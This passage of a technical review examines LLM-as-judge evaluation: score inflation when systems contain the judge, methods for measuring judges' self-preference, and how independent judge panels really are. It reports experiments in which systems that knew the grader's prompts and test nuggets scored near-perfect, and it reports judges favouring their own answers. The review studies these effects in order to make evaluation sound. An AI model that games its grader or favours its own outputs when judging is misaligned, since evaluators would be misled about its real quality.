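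In a simulation by Clarke and Dietz, every system re-ranked its results with Umbrela. Agreement between Umbrela and the human assessors then fell most among the best systems. For the top five, Kendall's tau was −0.40, which means that Umbrela and the assessors ordered 7 of the 10 pairs of systems differently.

This happened even though every system used the same re-ranker. Equal inflation would have left the ranking unchanged, but the best systems' scores were bunched near the maximum, so Umbrela had little room to distinguish them. Their human scores were also close together and came from few queries, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Agreement on the best 20 systems was already modest before the re-ranking, with a tau of 0.51, and it fell to 0.44.

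The simulation is also close to a worst case, because the systems used the same grades that later scored them. A real competition entry from Clarke's team did not have this advantage. The team deliberately built a system that collected passages from 15 preliminary searches and ranked them by GPT-4o's judgments. Umbrela also uses GPT-4o, but with a different prompt. The system ranked fifth by Umbrela's grades and 28th by human grades.

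Evaluators can try to limit score inflation by hiding the judge's prompt, combining several judges or using a judge from another model family. *DoGMaTiQ*, for example, relies on the difference between Claude and Llama models. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* objects that developers can build any of these safeguards into their systems too. This is true in principle, but secrecy can still reduce the inflation because developers have to guess the hidden prompt. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments on current systems in every round of evaluation. Developers can also train a model to imitate human judges, but they can't build in judgments that haven't been made yet.

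No study has yet followed the whole spiral over several years of competitions. The evidence shows that judges become less reliable when the systems they score contain them, but it doesn't show how quickly this is happening or how often a worse system has won as a result.

### What a system gains from knowing the evaluation

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each piece of knowledge about an evaluation can raise a score. The team built Crucible, a system that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The grader, Auto-ARGUE, checks whether the cited documents support each sentence and whether the report covers a list of *nuggets*, which are questions paired with the answers a good report should contain. People wrote the nuggets for all 19 report requests without help from an LLM. Crucible and the grader both used Llama 3.3 70B.

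Crucible normally writes its own list of nuggets and looks for sentences that answer them. The researchers then gave it parts of the evaluation:

| What Crucible knew | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| The grader's prompt for checking citations, used to discard sentences that failed | Citation support rose by 18% to 20% |
| The human nuggets | The share of nuggets covered rose by 44% to 59% |
| The prompts and the nuggets | 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on all four measures |

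The last row is an extreme case, since a system would rarely know the whole list. But Crucible sometimes guessed a human nugget exactly, such as the amount a court ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Human-written test material therefore protects an evaluation only if a language model can't predict it from the request.

Some of these changes also helped readers. The researchers compared two reports on one topic, one from ordinary Crucible and one from the version that had access to the prompts and nuggets. The researchers disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts, but one of them found the citations more faithful in the report from the version with access. This is weak evidence from the system's own developers, although discarding sentences that their sources don't support is sensible anyway.

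Results from a 2025 competition give a better idea of the inflation. In one task, filtering citations raised the support score from 0.83 to 0.99 according to Auto-ARGUE, an LLM grader, which gave all the filtered versions between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, versions of the system scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Because the tasks differed, the gap between these scores doesn't measure the inflation, but the human scores varied much more between versions than the LLM grader's did.

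### Separating real gains from inflation

To separate the two, an evaluator needs the same system with and without the selection step, and scores for both versions from the metric and from people. Suppose a search engine gets these results:

| Version | Judge's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Without re-ranking | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| With re-ranking | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Gain | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Before the re-ranking, the judge's scores were already 0.08 higher than people's, and comparing gains removes this difference. Of the 0.24 gain in the judge's score, 0.06 is real and 0.18 is inflation. Comparing only the final scores would have overstated the inflation as 0.26, because it would have included the original 0.08.

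This calculation assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which is rarely true and makes no sense for COMET. The evaluator can estimate how the scales relate from systems that don't use the metric to choose their output. If one extra COMET point usually goes with two extra points in human ratings, a 1.5-point COMET gain from MBR decoding should go with a 3-point gain in human ratings. If the human ratings rise by only 1 point, about a third of the apparent gain is real.

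Dietz and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* and apply it to the re-ranking simulation. Re-ranking improved the results for people but also made Umbrela worse at comparing the systems.

A second entry from Clarke's team shows that the real part of the improvement can be large. The team used an LLM judge to re-rank the results of the competition's baseline system. Under human judgments, the baseline would have come ninth, and the re-ranked version came fourth. Under Umbrela, the baseline would have come seventh, and the re-ranked version came third. The improvement in rank was no larger under Umbrela than under human judgments, although ranks don't show how much the underlying scores rose.

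If human ratings are too expensive to collect for every system, the evaluator should collect them for the systems that use the metric to choose their output and for the same systems without that selection step.

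## Testing whether an LLM judge favours its own answers

A language model may overrate an answer because it wrote it, much as a metric can overrate a translation because it helped to choose it. *Self-preference* is the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over an equally good one from another model. It is hard to measure because researchers must first find answers that are equally good. They have tried four main ways of doing this, and the same judge can look strongly biased under one method and barely biased under another.

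To compare them, suppose a judge and a rival model each answer 100 questions. The judge gets 60 right. The rival gets 40 right, failing the 40 questions that the judge failed and 20 more. The judge then marks all 200 answers without seeing who wrote them:

| Answers | Number | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, right | 60 | 60 |
| Its own, wrong | 40 | 24 |
| Rival's, right | 40 | 40 |
| Rival's, wrong, on questions the judge also failed | 40 | 20 |
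| Rival's, wrong, on questions the judge got right | 20 | 1 |

On the 40 questions that both models failed, the judge passes 60% of its own wrong answers and 50% of the rival's. Its self-preference therefore accounts for four extra passes, or 4 points of its score of 84.

### The raw gap

Early studies, from 2023 and 2024, typically compared the scores a judge gave to its own answers and to other models' answers:

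raw gap = average score for own answers − average score for others' answers

In the example, the judge gives its own answers 84 and the rival's 61, a gap of 23 points. Its answers are in fact better by 20 points, so the raw gap reflects both better quality and favouritism.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a judge's raw preference for its own family can be. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers from those families, and no judge saw an answer it had written. Each judge's raw preference for its own family correlated at 0.95 with how good that family's answers were. Qwen, the strongest family, seemed to favour itself by 16 percentage points, while Yi, the weakest, seemed to have no bias. The study then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, and measured, for example, how much more often Yi chose Yi's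 answers than the other judges did. On this measure, Qwen and Yi both favoured their own families by 7.6 points.

### Subtracting the verdict of outside judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, have outside judges assess the same answers. Their *DBG score* is the difference between the possibly biased judge and these "gold" judges:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − outside judges' win rate for those answers

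The win rate is the share of comparisons that the judge's answers win against another model's answers. The outside judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

The subtraction matters because a judge can seem to favour its own answers when it may be underrating them. When Qwen 2.5 72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, more than the 50.0% that Llama gave it. Outside judges gave Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that it slightly underrated its own answers.

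The outside judges make mistakes too. On 100 pairs that people also compared, the judges gave the stronger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%. The totals are close, but the judges and the people agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Two sets of random choices with the same totals would agree on about 54.

A more serious fault is that the DBG score counts leniency and guessing as self-preference. In the example, the score is 84 − 60 = 24 points, although the judge also scores the rival 21 points too high. When comparing pairs, a judge that picks at random gives itself half of the wins, so if its answers deserve only 10% of them, its DBG score is 40 points without any favouritism.

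This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found the most bias in small models. For Qwen 2.5 models paired with Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion.

### Adjusting for leniency with a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use other models' answers to estimate how lenient each judge is. They fit a regression, a formula that predicts each score a judge gives:

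judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self term + family term + error

Each judge has its own leniency and slope. The slope shows how closely the judge's scores follow people's. The self term is the extra score a judge gives its own answer compared with another answer that people rate equally. The family term applies only to answers from related models. The full formula also adjusts for differences between the criteria, such as completeness and conciseness.

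In the example, the human score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge passes every right answer, whoever wrote it, but it passes 60% of its own wrong answers and only 35% of the rival's (21 of 60). The gap in the judge's favour is therefore 0 points on right answers and 25 points on wrong ones. Right and wrong answers happen to have equal weight in this regression, so the self term is the average of the two gaps, 12.5 points.

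Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 outputs by giving 596 prompts to nine models. Three people rated each output on six criteria, and the nine models rated the outputs as well. The main results were:

| Self-preference | Judges |
|---|---|
| Positive | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Almost none | Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Negative | Llama 3 8B |

Llama 3 8B rated its own answers especially harshly on faithfulness to the source text. The other three judges, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models, showed little bias in a check that replaced the human ratings with other models' ratings. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but the differences between models were also small. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o can differ by as little as 0.02 on a scale from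 0 to 1, which is about the size of the self-preference.

Noise in the human ratings can distort the self term by lowering the slope, so that the regression removes too little of the real difference in quality. If noise halved the slope in the example, the self term would rise from 12.5 to almost 18 points. The regression would then overstate self-preference in strong models and understate it in weak ones. The three raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 out of 1, though this measure tends to be low when most ratings are high. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed significant self-preference when Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out the two weakest models' answers.

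The regression also doesn't account for how hard each question is for the judge, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge may affect their estimates. In the example, the judge's own mistakes are all on questions it couldn't answer. A third of the rival's mistakes are on questions the judge could answer, and it catches 19 of those 20. The regression counts this as harshness towards the rival, which is why it gives 12.5 points instead of 4.

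### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, solve this problem by comparing answers to the same question:

1. Find a question where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. Show the judge both answers in both orders, and record its average probability of voting for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability of voting for this substitute.
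4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average the result over all such questions.

surplus = probability of voting for own losing answer − probability of voting for a substitute losing answer

A judge that only guesses votes for both answers equally often, so its surplus is zero. The example uses pass rates instead of votes, and the surplus is 60% − 50% = 10 points. Over the 40 questions the judge failed, this adds 4 points to its score, which is the correct amount.

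Roytburg and colleagues used this control to repeat four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 16 models and nine datasets. It reversed the relation between size and bias. The following results are for Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with Llama 3.1 70B writing the reference answers:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for own losing answer | Surplus over substitute |
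|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge voted for its own losing answers about half the time and for the substitutes about as often, which is what random guessing would produce. The largest judge made fewer than half as many of these mistakes, but it made them about twice as often when the losing answer was its own as when it was a substitute.

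### How much self-preference remained

The best-known figure from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is 89.6%, but descriptions of it conflict. The introduction gives it as the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The abstract applies it to the results that stayed statistically significant, and a lay summary treats it as the share of reported cases without true self-preference.

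The tables support the introduction. For each of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, Roytburg and colleagues report how much smaller the surplus is than the original rate of votes for the judge's own losing answers. The average reduction is 89.6% without two datasets of news summaries and 93.5% with them, so 89.6% is not the share of cases that showed no bias. The surplus was still significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations.

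Without the news summaries, the judges voted for their own losing answers about 39% of the time and for the substitutes about 34%. Most of these votes would have been wrong whoever wrote the answer. The judges were also about as uncertain when voting on a substitute as on their own answer, which suggests the uncertainty came mainly from the question.

Some judges still favoured themselves strongly. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own losing answers 43.5% of the time and for the substitutes about 20.6%, a surplus of 22.9 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the surplus was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Seven of the 11 judges had a significant surplus on MMLU, but only two did on a set of mathematics problems.

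Asking the judge to reason before voting did not reliably help. Llama 3.3 70B's surplus fell to 9.7 points on MMLU, but Qwen 2.5 14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points on mathematics. The runs with and without reasoning used very different numbers of questions, so these changes are only rough estimates.

### Testing the substitutes and the labels

A substitute from a related model can hide bias. If the judge in the example passed 22 of a relative's 40 wrong answers, using that relative as the substitute would halve the surplus from 10 points to 5. This could easily happen, since the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study favoured their own families by an average of 6.7 points.

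Roytburg and colleagues allowed related models as substitutes but also repeated the analysis without models from the judge's own provider. Excluding those models raised the average surplus by only 0.3 points, so including related models probably masked little of the bias here. The check would miss a model from another company trained on the judge's answers, which can create similar favouritism through preference leakage.

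The labels are a bigger problem for open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, the same three outside judges that Chen and colleagues used decided which answers were worse. For the news summaries, GPT-5 decided which were worse when the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which come from the same developer as GPT-5. Both voted for the substitutes 18 to 23 points more often than for their own losing summaries.

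The judges' apparent bias against their own summaries could also come from GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 favours the GPT style, a GPT-4 summary has to be unusually poor to lose, while a decent substitute may lose. GPT-4 would then be right to prefer the substitute. These results are therefore weak evidence about self-preference, and the average without them is more informative.

The bias on MMLU doesn't depend on such labels because the questions have known answers. But the judge might still prefer its own wrong answer just because it judges that option correct, and a substitute may give a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran another check using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge.

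Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, the surplus in this check was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. These judges seem to have favoured something in their own explanations as well as the conclusion. Most other judges had a surplus near or below zero. For a few, the sign of the surplus changed depending on how the researchers chose the substitutes, so small surpluses are not reliable.

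### Current models as judges of medical answers

Most of the judges in these studies are now old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers from best (1) to worst (8), without seeing who wrote them. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

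answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was about half as large. Ansari and colleagues also calculated two other measures for the medical questions, and the three often disagreed:

| Judge | Answer rank bias | Own score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) | Own win rate |
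|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Like the raw gap, the win rate can be high because the judge's own answers are better. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer above the others, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest. The score difference includes the judge's leniency, as the DBG score does. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked those answers much higher than they did.

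Guessing can still produce a positive answer rank bias without any self-preference. Random ranking would put a judge's own answers at 4.5 on average. The other judges put the answers of the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, at about 7, so Qwen would have a bias of about +2.5 if it ranked at random. Its actual bias of +0.32 is therefore hard to interpret. Guessing can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

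GPT-5.6 Sol might still be right and the others wrong. The study shows that judges tend to favour their own answers when they disagree, but it does not show which judge is correct, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

### Whether the bias follows the text or the label

A judge may favour its own answer because of something in the text or because a label names the author. The medical judges favoured their own answers when the names were hidden, so they must have responded to the text. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

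Familiar wording is a likely cause of this bias. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to every answer. A typical token in text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable as one from another family. Adjusting for these probabilities reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because something else could make the same text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be favoured.

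The bias also fell when Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style. The DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Some of this drop may reflect rewritten answers that were closer in quality, rather than less bias. Closer answers would move the outside judges' win rates towards 50%, which lowers the DBG score of a judge that often guesses.

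Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 prepared sentences. Each model chose 20 elements and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 selections without knowing who had made them. Seven rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

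After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero when two judges that gave nearly every selection similar ratings were excluded. The models had recognisable tastes, since a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Shared taste alone was therefore not enough to create an average bias, which supports the idea that wording matters. Self-preference still varied widely between individual judges.

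In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false:

| Who made the selection | Rating when labelled as the judge's own | Rating when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the ratings by about 0.4 points, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for the others. The true author made almost no difference because Chae and colleagues paired selections that each judge had rated similarly without labels, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the true author.

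The effect also appeared with 90 research proposals that the models wrote and another model rewrote in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

Real model names can have a different effect because they carry a reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, swapped the names on texts that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the text. This may also help explain why showing names didn't increase self-preference in the medical study. A judge may not connect a model's name with itself, whereas the words "your own" directly identify the text as the judge's.

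Evaluators should hide the author, because this removes the effect of the label and costs almost nothing.

### Judges that read images

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can read images. Each model captioned 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without. This produced about 1.3 million scores in total.

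To adjust for leniency, Koyama and colleagues put each judge's average scores for the 12 models on a common scale. For each model's captions, they then calculated how many standard deviations the model's own score was above the average of the 12 judges' scores. All 12 models scored their own captions above this average, both with and without the human captions. With the human captions included, the gap ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which described beehives and a beekeeper that were not in the picture.

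These numbers measure how unusual a judge's score is, but not how many points the judge adds. With 12 judges, the highest possible result is about 3.3, and a judge would get it by scoring its own captions even slightly higher than the other 11 did, if those 11 agreed exactly. One extreme judge can also distort the others' results. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions such low scores that leaving LLaVA-1.5 out nearly doubled Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference, from 0.49 to 0.93.

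Some related models also favoured one another. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two later LLaVA models that reused parts of its training material. The study covers only captions. Because its measure of self-preference uses no human judgment of which captions are better, it can't rule out that some of these judges made more mistakes on captions for images they had described wrongly, as Roytburg and colleagues found for text.

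### A test for a single judge

The substitute-answer method is the best starting point for an evaluator because it compares answers to the same question. It needs about 400 questions that the judge and at least one unrelated model both get wrong. The correct answers should come from people, program tests or another source that isn't a language model.

1. For each question, collect wrong answers from the judge, a related model and two or more unrelated models. Include some unrelated answers that reach the same wrong conclusion as the judge.
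2. Remove the names, shuffle the answers and have the judge mark them with the prompt from the real evaluation. If that evaluation compares pairs, set each answer against the same better answer and use both orders.
3. For each question, subtract the pass rate of the unrelated models' answers from that of the judge's own answer. Average the differences to get the surplus.
4. Repeat the comparison on questions where the judge and an unrelated model both answered correctly.
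5. Have the judge mark the wrong answers again after another model has rewritten them all in one style. Then repeat the original test with "your own answer" or "another model's answer" added at random.

The test needs enough questions to detect the bias. Suppose the true surplus is 10 points and the judge gives its own answer and the unrelated answer different verdicts on 40% of the questions. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points. With 40, it is about 19 points, which is too wide to detect the surplus.

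| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus near zero, with a small margin of error | Little or no self-preference, though the judge may still pass too many wrong answers from everyone | Keep the judge if its overall error rate is acceptable |
| Surplus that disappears when the unrelated answers have the same wrong conclusion | The judge believes its own mistakes | Give the judge the correct answers, or use one that knows the subject better |
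| Surplus that remains with the same wrong conclusion but shrinks after rewriting | The judge favours its own style | Use a judge that writes differently, and test it too |
| Related model's wrong answers also pass more often than unrelated ones | The judge favours its family | Use an unrelated judge for the whole family |
| Marks change when only the label changes | The judge responds to the stated author | Hide the author |
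| Margin of error that includes both zero and a harmful surplus | The test is inconclusive | Add more questions |

The evaluator can then estimate the effect on the judge's own score:

inflation = error rate × surplus on wrong answers + accuracy × surplus on right answers

For a model that is 70% accurate, a surplus of 10 points on wrong answers and 2 points on right ones adds 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points to its overall score. If the judge's own model leads a rival by less than that, the lead may come entirely from self-preference.

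## Deciding whether a panel of judges is independent enough

Evaluators often replace a single judge with a panel and use its average score or majority vote. This reduces the effect of any one member's self-preference. If one of five judges scores its own answers 10 points too high, the panel's average for those answers rises by only 2. But a panel can't reduce an error that all its members make, so it helps less the more their errors overlap.

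### What averaging removes

Suppose each judge's error has a common part, which is the same for every judge, and a separate part, which is independent of the other judges. Averaging k judges shrinks only the separate part:

variance of the average error = common variance + separate variance / k

If the common variance is 0.4 and the separate variance is 0.6, a single judge's error has a variance of 1. Averaging nine judges lowers it to 0.4 + 0.6/9, or about 0.47, and adding more judges can't lower it below 0.4. If each judge's error still had a variance of 1 but none of it were common, averaging nine judges would lower it to about 0.11.

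The *effective number of judges* is how many independent judges would give the same variance as the panel. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

The effective number of judges falls from k at φ = 0 to one at φ = 1. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the effective number is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6.

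### Nine judges worth about two

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for an event. For each item, 100 people had given an answer, and the most common answer counted as correct.

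| Dataset | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from a simulation. The simulated judges made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones did on items of similar difficulty, but they voted independently.

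On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, compared with over 99.9% expected from independent votes. A unanimous vote was still more reliable than a split one, since the majority was right on 63.1% of the other items.

Changing how the votes were combined hardly helped. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the MNLI accuracy to 72.2%. A method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes lowered it to 70.7%. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting across the three datasets and RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. Giving less weight to correlated judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

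Some of the correlation arises because certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these datasets, even if each person's answer were drawn independently. Item difficulty, divided into ten levels, explained about 13% to 34% of the panel's shortfall, depending on the dataset. This may be an underestimate, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different items hard. Some of the panel's mistakes were also defensible. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, no answer had the support of half the people. Even a much more varied panel would therefore probably not reach 94% accuracy.

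### The number depends on the purpose

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested 32 mostly newer models on the same three datasets. By Kohli's measure, the larger panel was still worth only about two judges. But the study argues that this measure is too narrow when people legitimately disagree, because it only records whether each judge chose the most common answer.

Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% choose another and 10% choose a third, while all 32 judges choose the most common label. The panel's majority vote is right, but its vote shares poorly estimate how opinion is split. Their squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The answers of m randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error of 0.54/m, so the panel estimates the split about as well as two people would.

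The study calculated this for whole datasets, along with a measure of how much the judges' deviations from the human split varied:

| What the effective number describes | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against the most common answer | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Error in estimating the split of opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

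Kohli's measure counts independent judges, while the other two count randomly chosen people. The variety score is the most favorable to the panel, but it doesn't show whether the panel's average is accurate, since judges can deviate in many directions while their average is still far from people's. For estimating the split of opinion, the 32 judges are as useful as two to four people. The study projects that adding any number of similar judges would not raise this above about four.

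### Why a panel with few effective judges can still win

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) made 21 judges by giving each of seven models three different prompts. The judges decided whether a product description supported a stated attribute such as colour, contradicted it or left it unclear. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Yet the majority vote was 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

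Part of this lead comes from the answer key. A language model generated the products with intended labels, and the researchers accepted a label without human review when the panel's majority agreed with it. This settled 88.9% of the labels. An expert who checked 400 of them overturned 12, from which Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of all labels are still wrong. The panel is scored as correct on all of these wrong labels. If the best judge had correctly dissented on half of them, the panel's true lead would be about 1 point instead of 3, and if it had correctly dissented on three quarters, the lead would disappear.

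The rest of the lead is compatible with a low effective number, because that number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Consider two panels of three judges who answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both panels, each judge is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation is therefore 0.25 and the effective number is 2 for both panels, but the mistakes can fall in different places:

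| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 92% | 76% |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 87.5% | 100% |

Each judge is right 80% of the time. Panel A's vote is much more accurate than that, and panel B's is less accurate. But panel A's unanimous verdicts are less reliable than panel B's, because when judges on panel A share a mistake, all three make it.

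Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on 17 (5.2%), while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Scarinci and colleagues' judges were apparently closer to panel A, since enough of their mistakes were minority views for the vote to correct them. The task may explain some of this. A product description often states the answer, while Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree. But even when the answers are clear, a panel can be less accurate than a single judge. On RewardBench, where the right choices are known, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 95.5% accurate alone and Kohli's panel only 92.7%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the accuracy of the panel's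 vote as well as the panel's effective number.

### An error that the scores cannot reveal

Measuring either quantity requires the right answers. An example shows why the judges' scores alone can't replace them, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Suppose three judges score two answers out of 10, and consider two possibilities for the answers' true quality:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | True quality, case 1 | True quality, case 2 |
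|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Answer B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

In case 1 the panel ranks the answers correctly, with judge 2 a little harsh and judge 3 a little lenient. In case 2 all three judges also overrate A by 2 points and underrate B by 2 points, so the panel picks the worse answer. The scores and the disagreements are identical in both cases. Each judge's average leniency is also the same in both cases, so knowing the average quality of the two answers wouldn't help tell the cases apart.

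The general proof works the same way. A score is the true quality plus the judge's error. If an answer's quality were 2 points lower and every judge's error on it 2 points higher, the scores would be the same. No statistic calculated only from the scores can distinguish these cases, however it weights the judges. The evaluator needs either outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption. Gorbett and colleagues' test for shared mistakes needs no labels because it assumes that exactly one of two opposed claims is true.

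Low disagreement can even accompany a worse panel, because disagreement reflects only the separate errors. Take two panels of five judges whose individual errors all have a variance of 1:

| | Mostly common errors | Mostly separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common variance | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Separate variance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected disagreement (variance of the scores within the panel) | 0.08 | 0.72 |
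| Variance of the average error | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The panel that disagrees nine times as much has less than a third of the error variance.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) shows this with real data. Six language models imitated survey respondents from 12 countries, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Zerhoudi used human answers from seven countries to estimate the common error on each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The models' disagreement didn't change, because every model received the same correction.

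About 65% of the shared error was also the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Inflation cancels out in the same way when an evaluator compares two candidates whose scores are inflated equally.

Disagreement among the judges is still useful for deciding which answers people should check first. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a multilingual set of riddles, human graders disagreed more often on the answers that divided the LLM judges. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and someone who checked only the disputed answers would miss the shared errors.

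A stronger judge is a poor substitute for outside evidence, even if it doesn't share the panel's mistakes. When it scores an answer too low, every panel member appears to have scored that answer too high, so the stronger judge's random errors look like errors the panel members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference judges can correct for these random errors, provided the reference judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. In practice, such judges may not measure the same thing. The two they compared had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

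### Leaving out the candidate's own model

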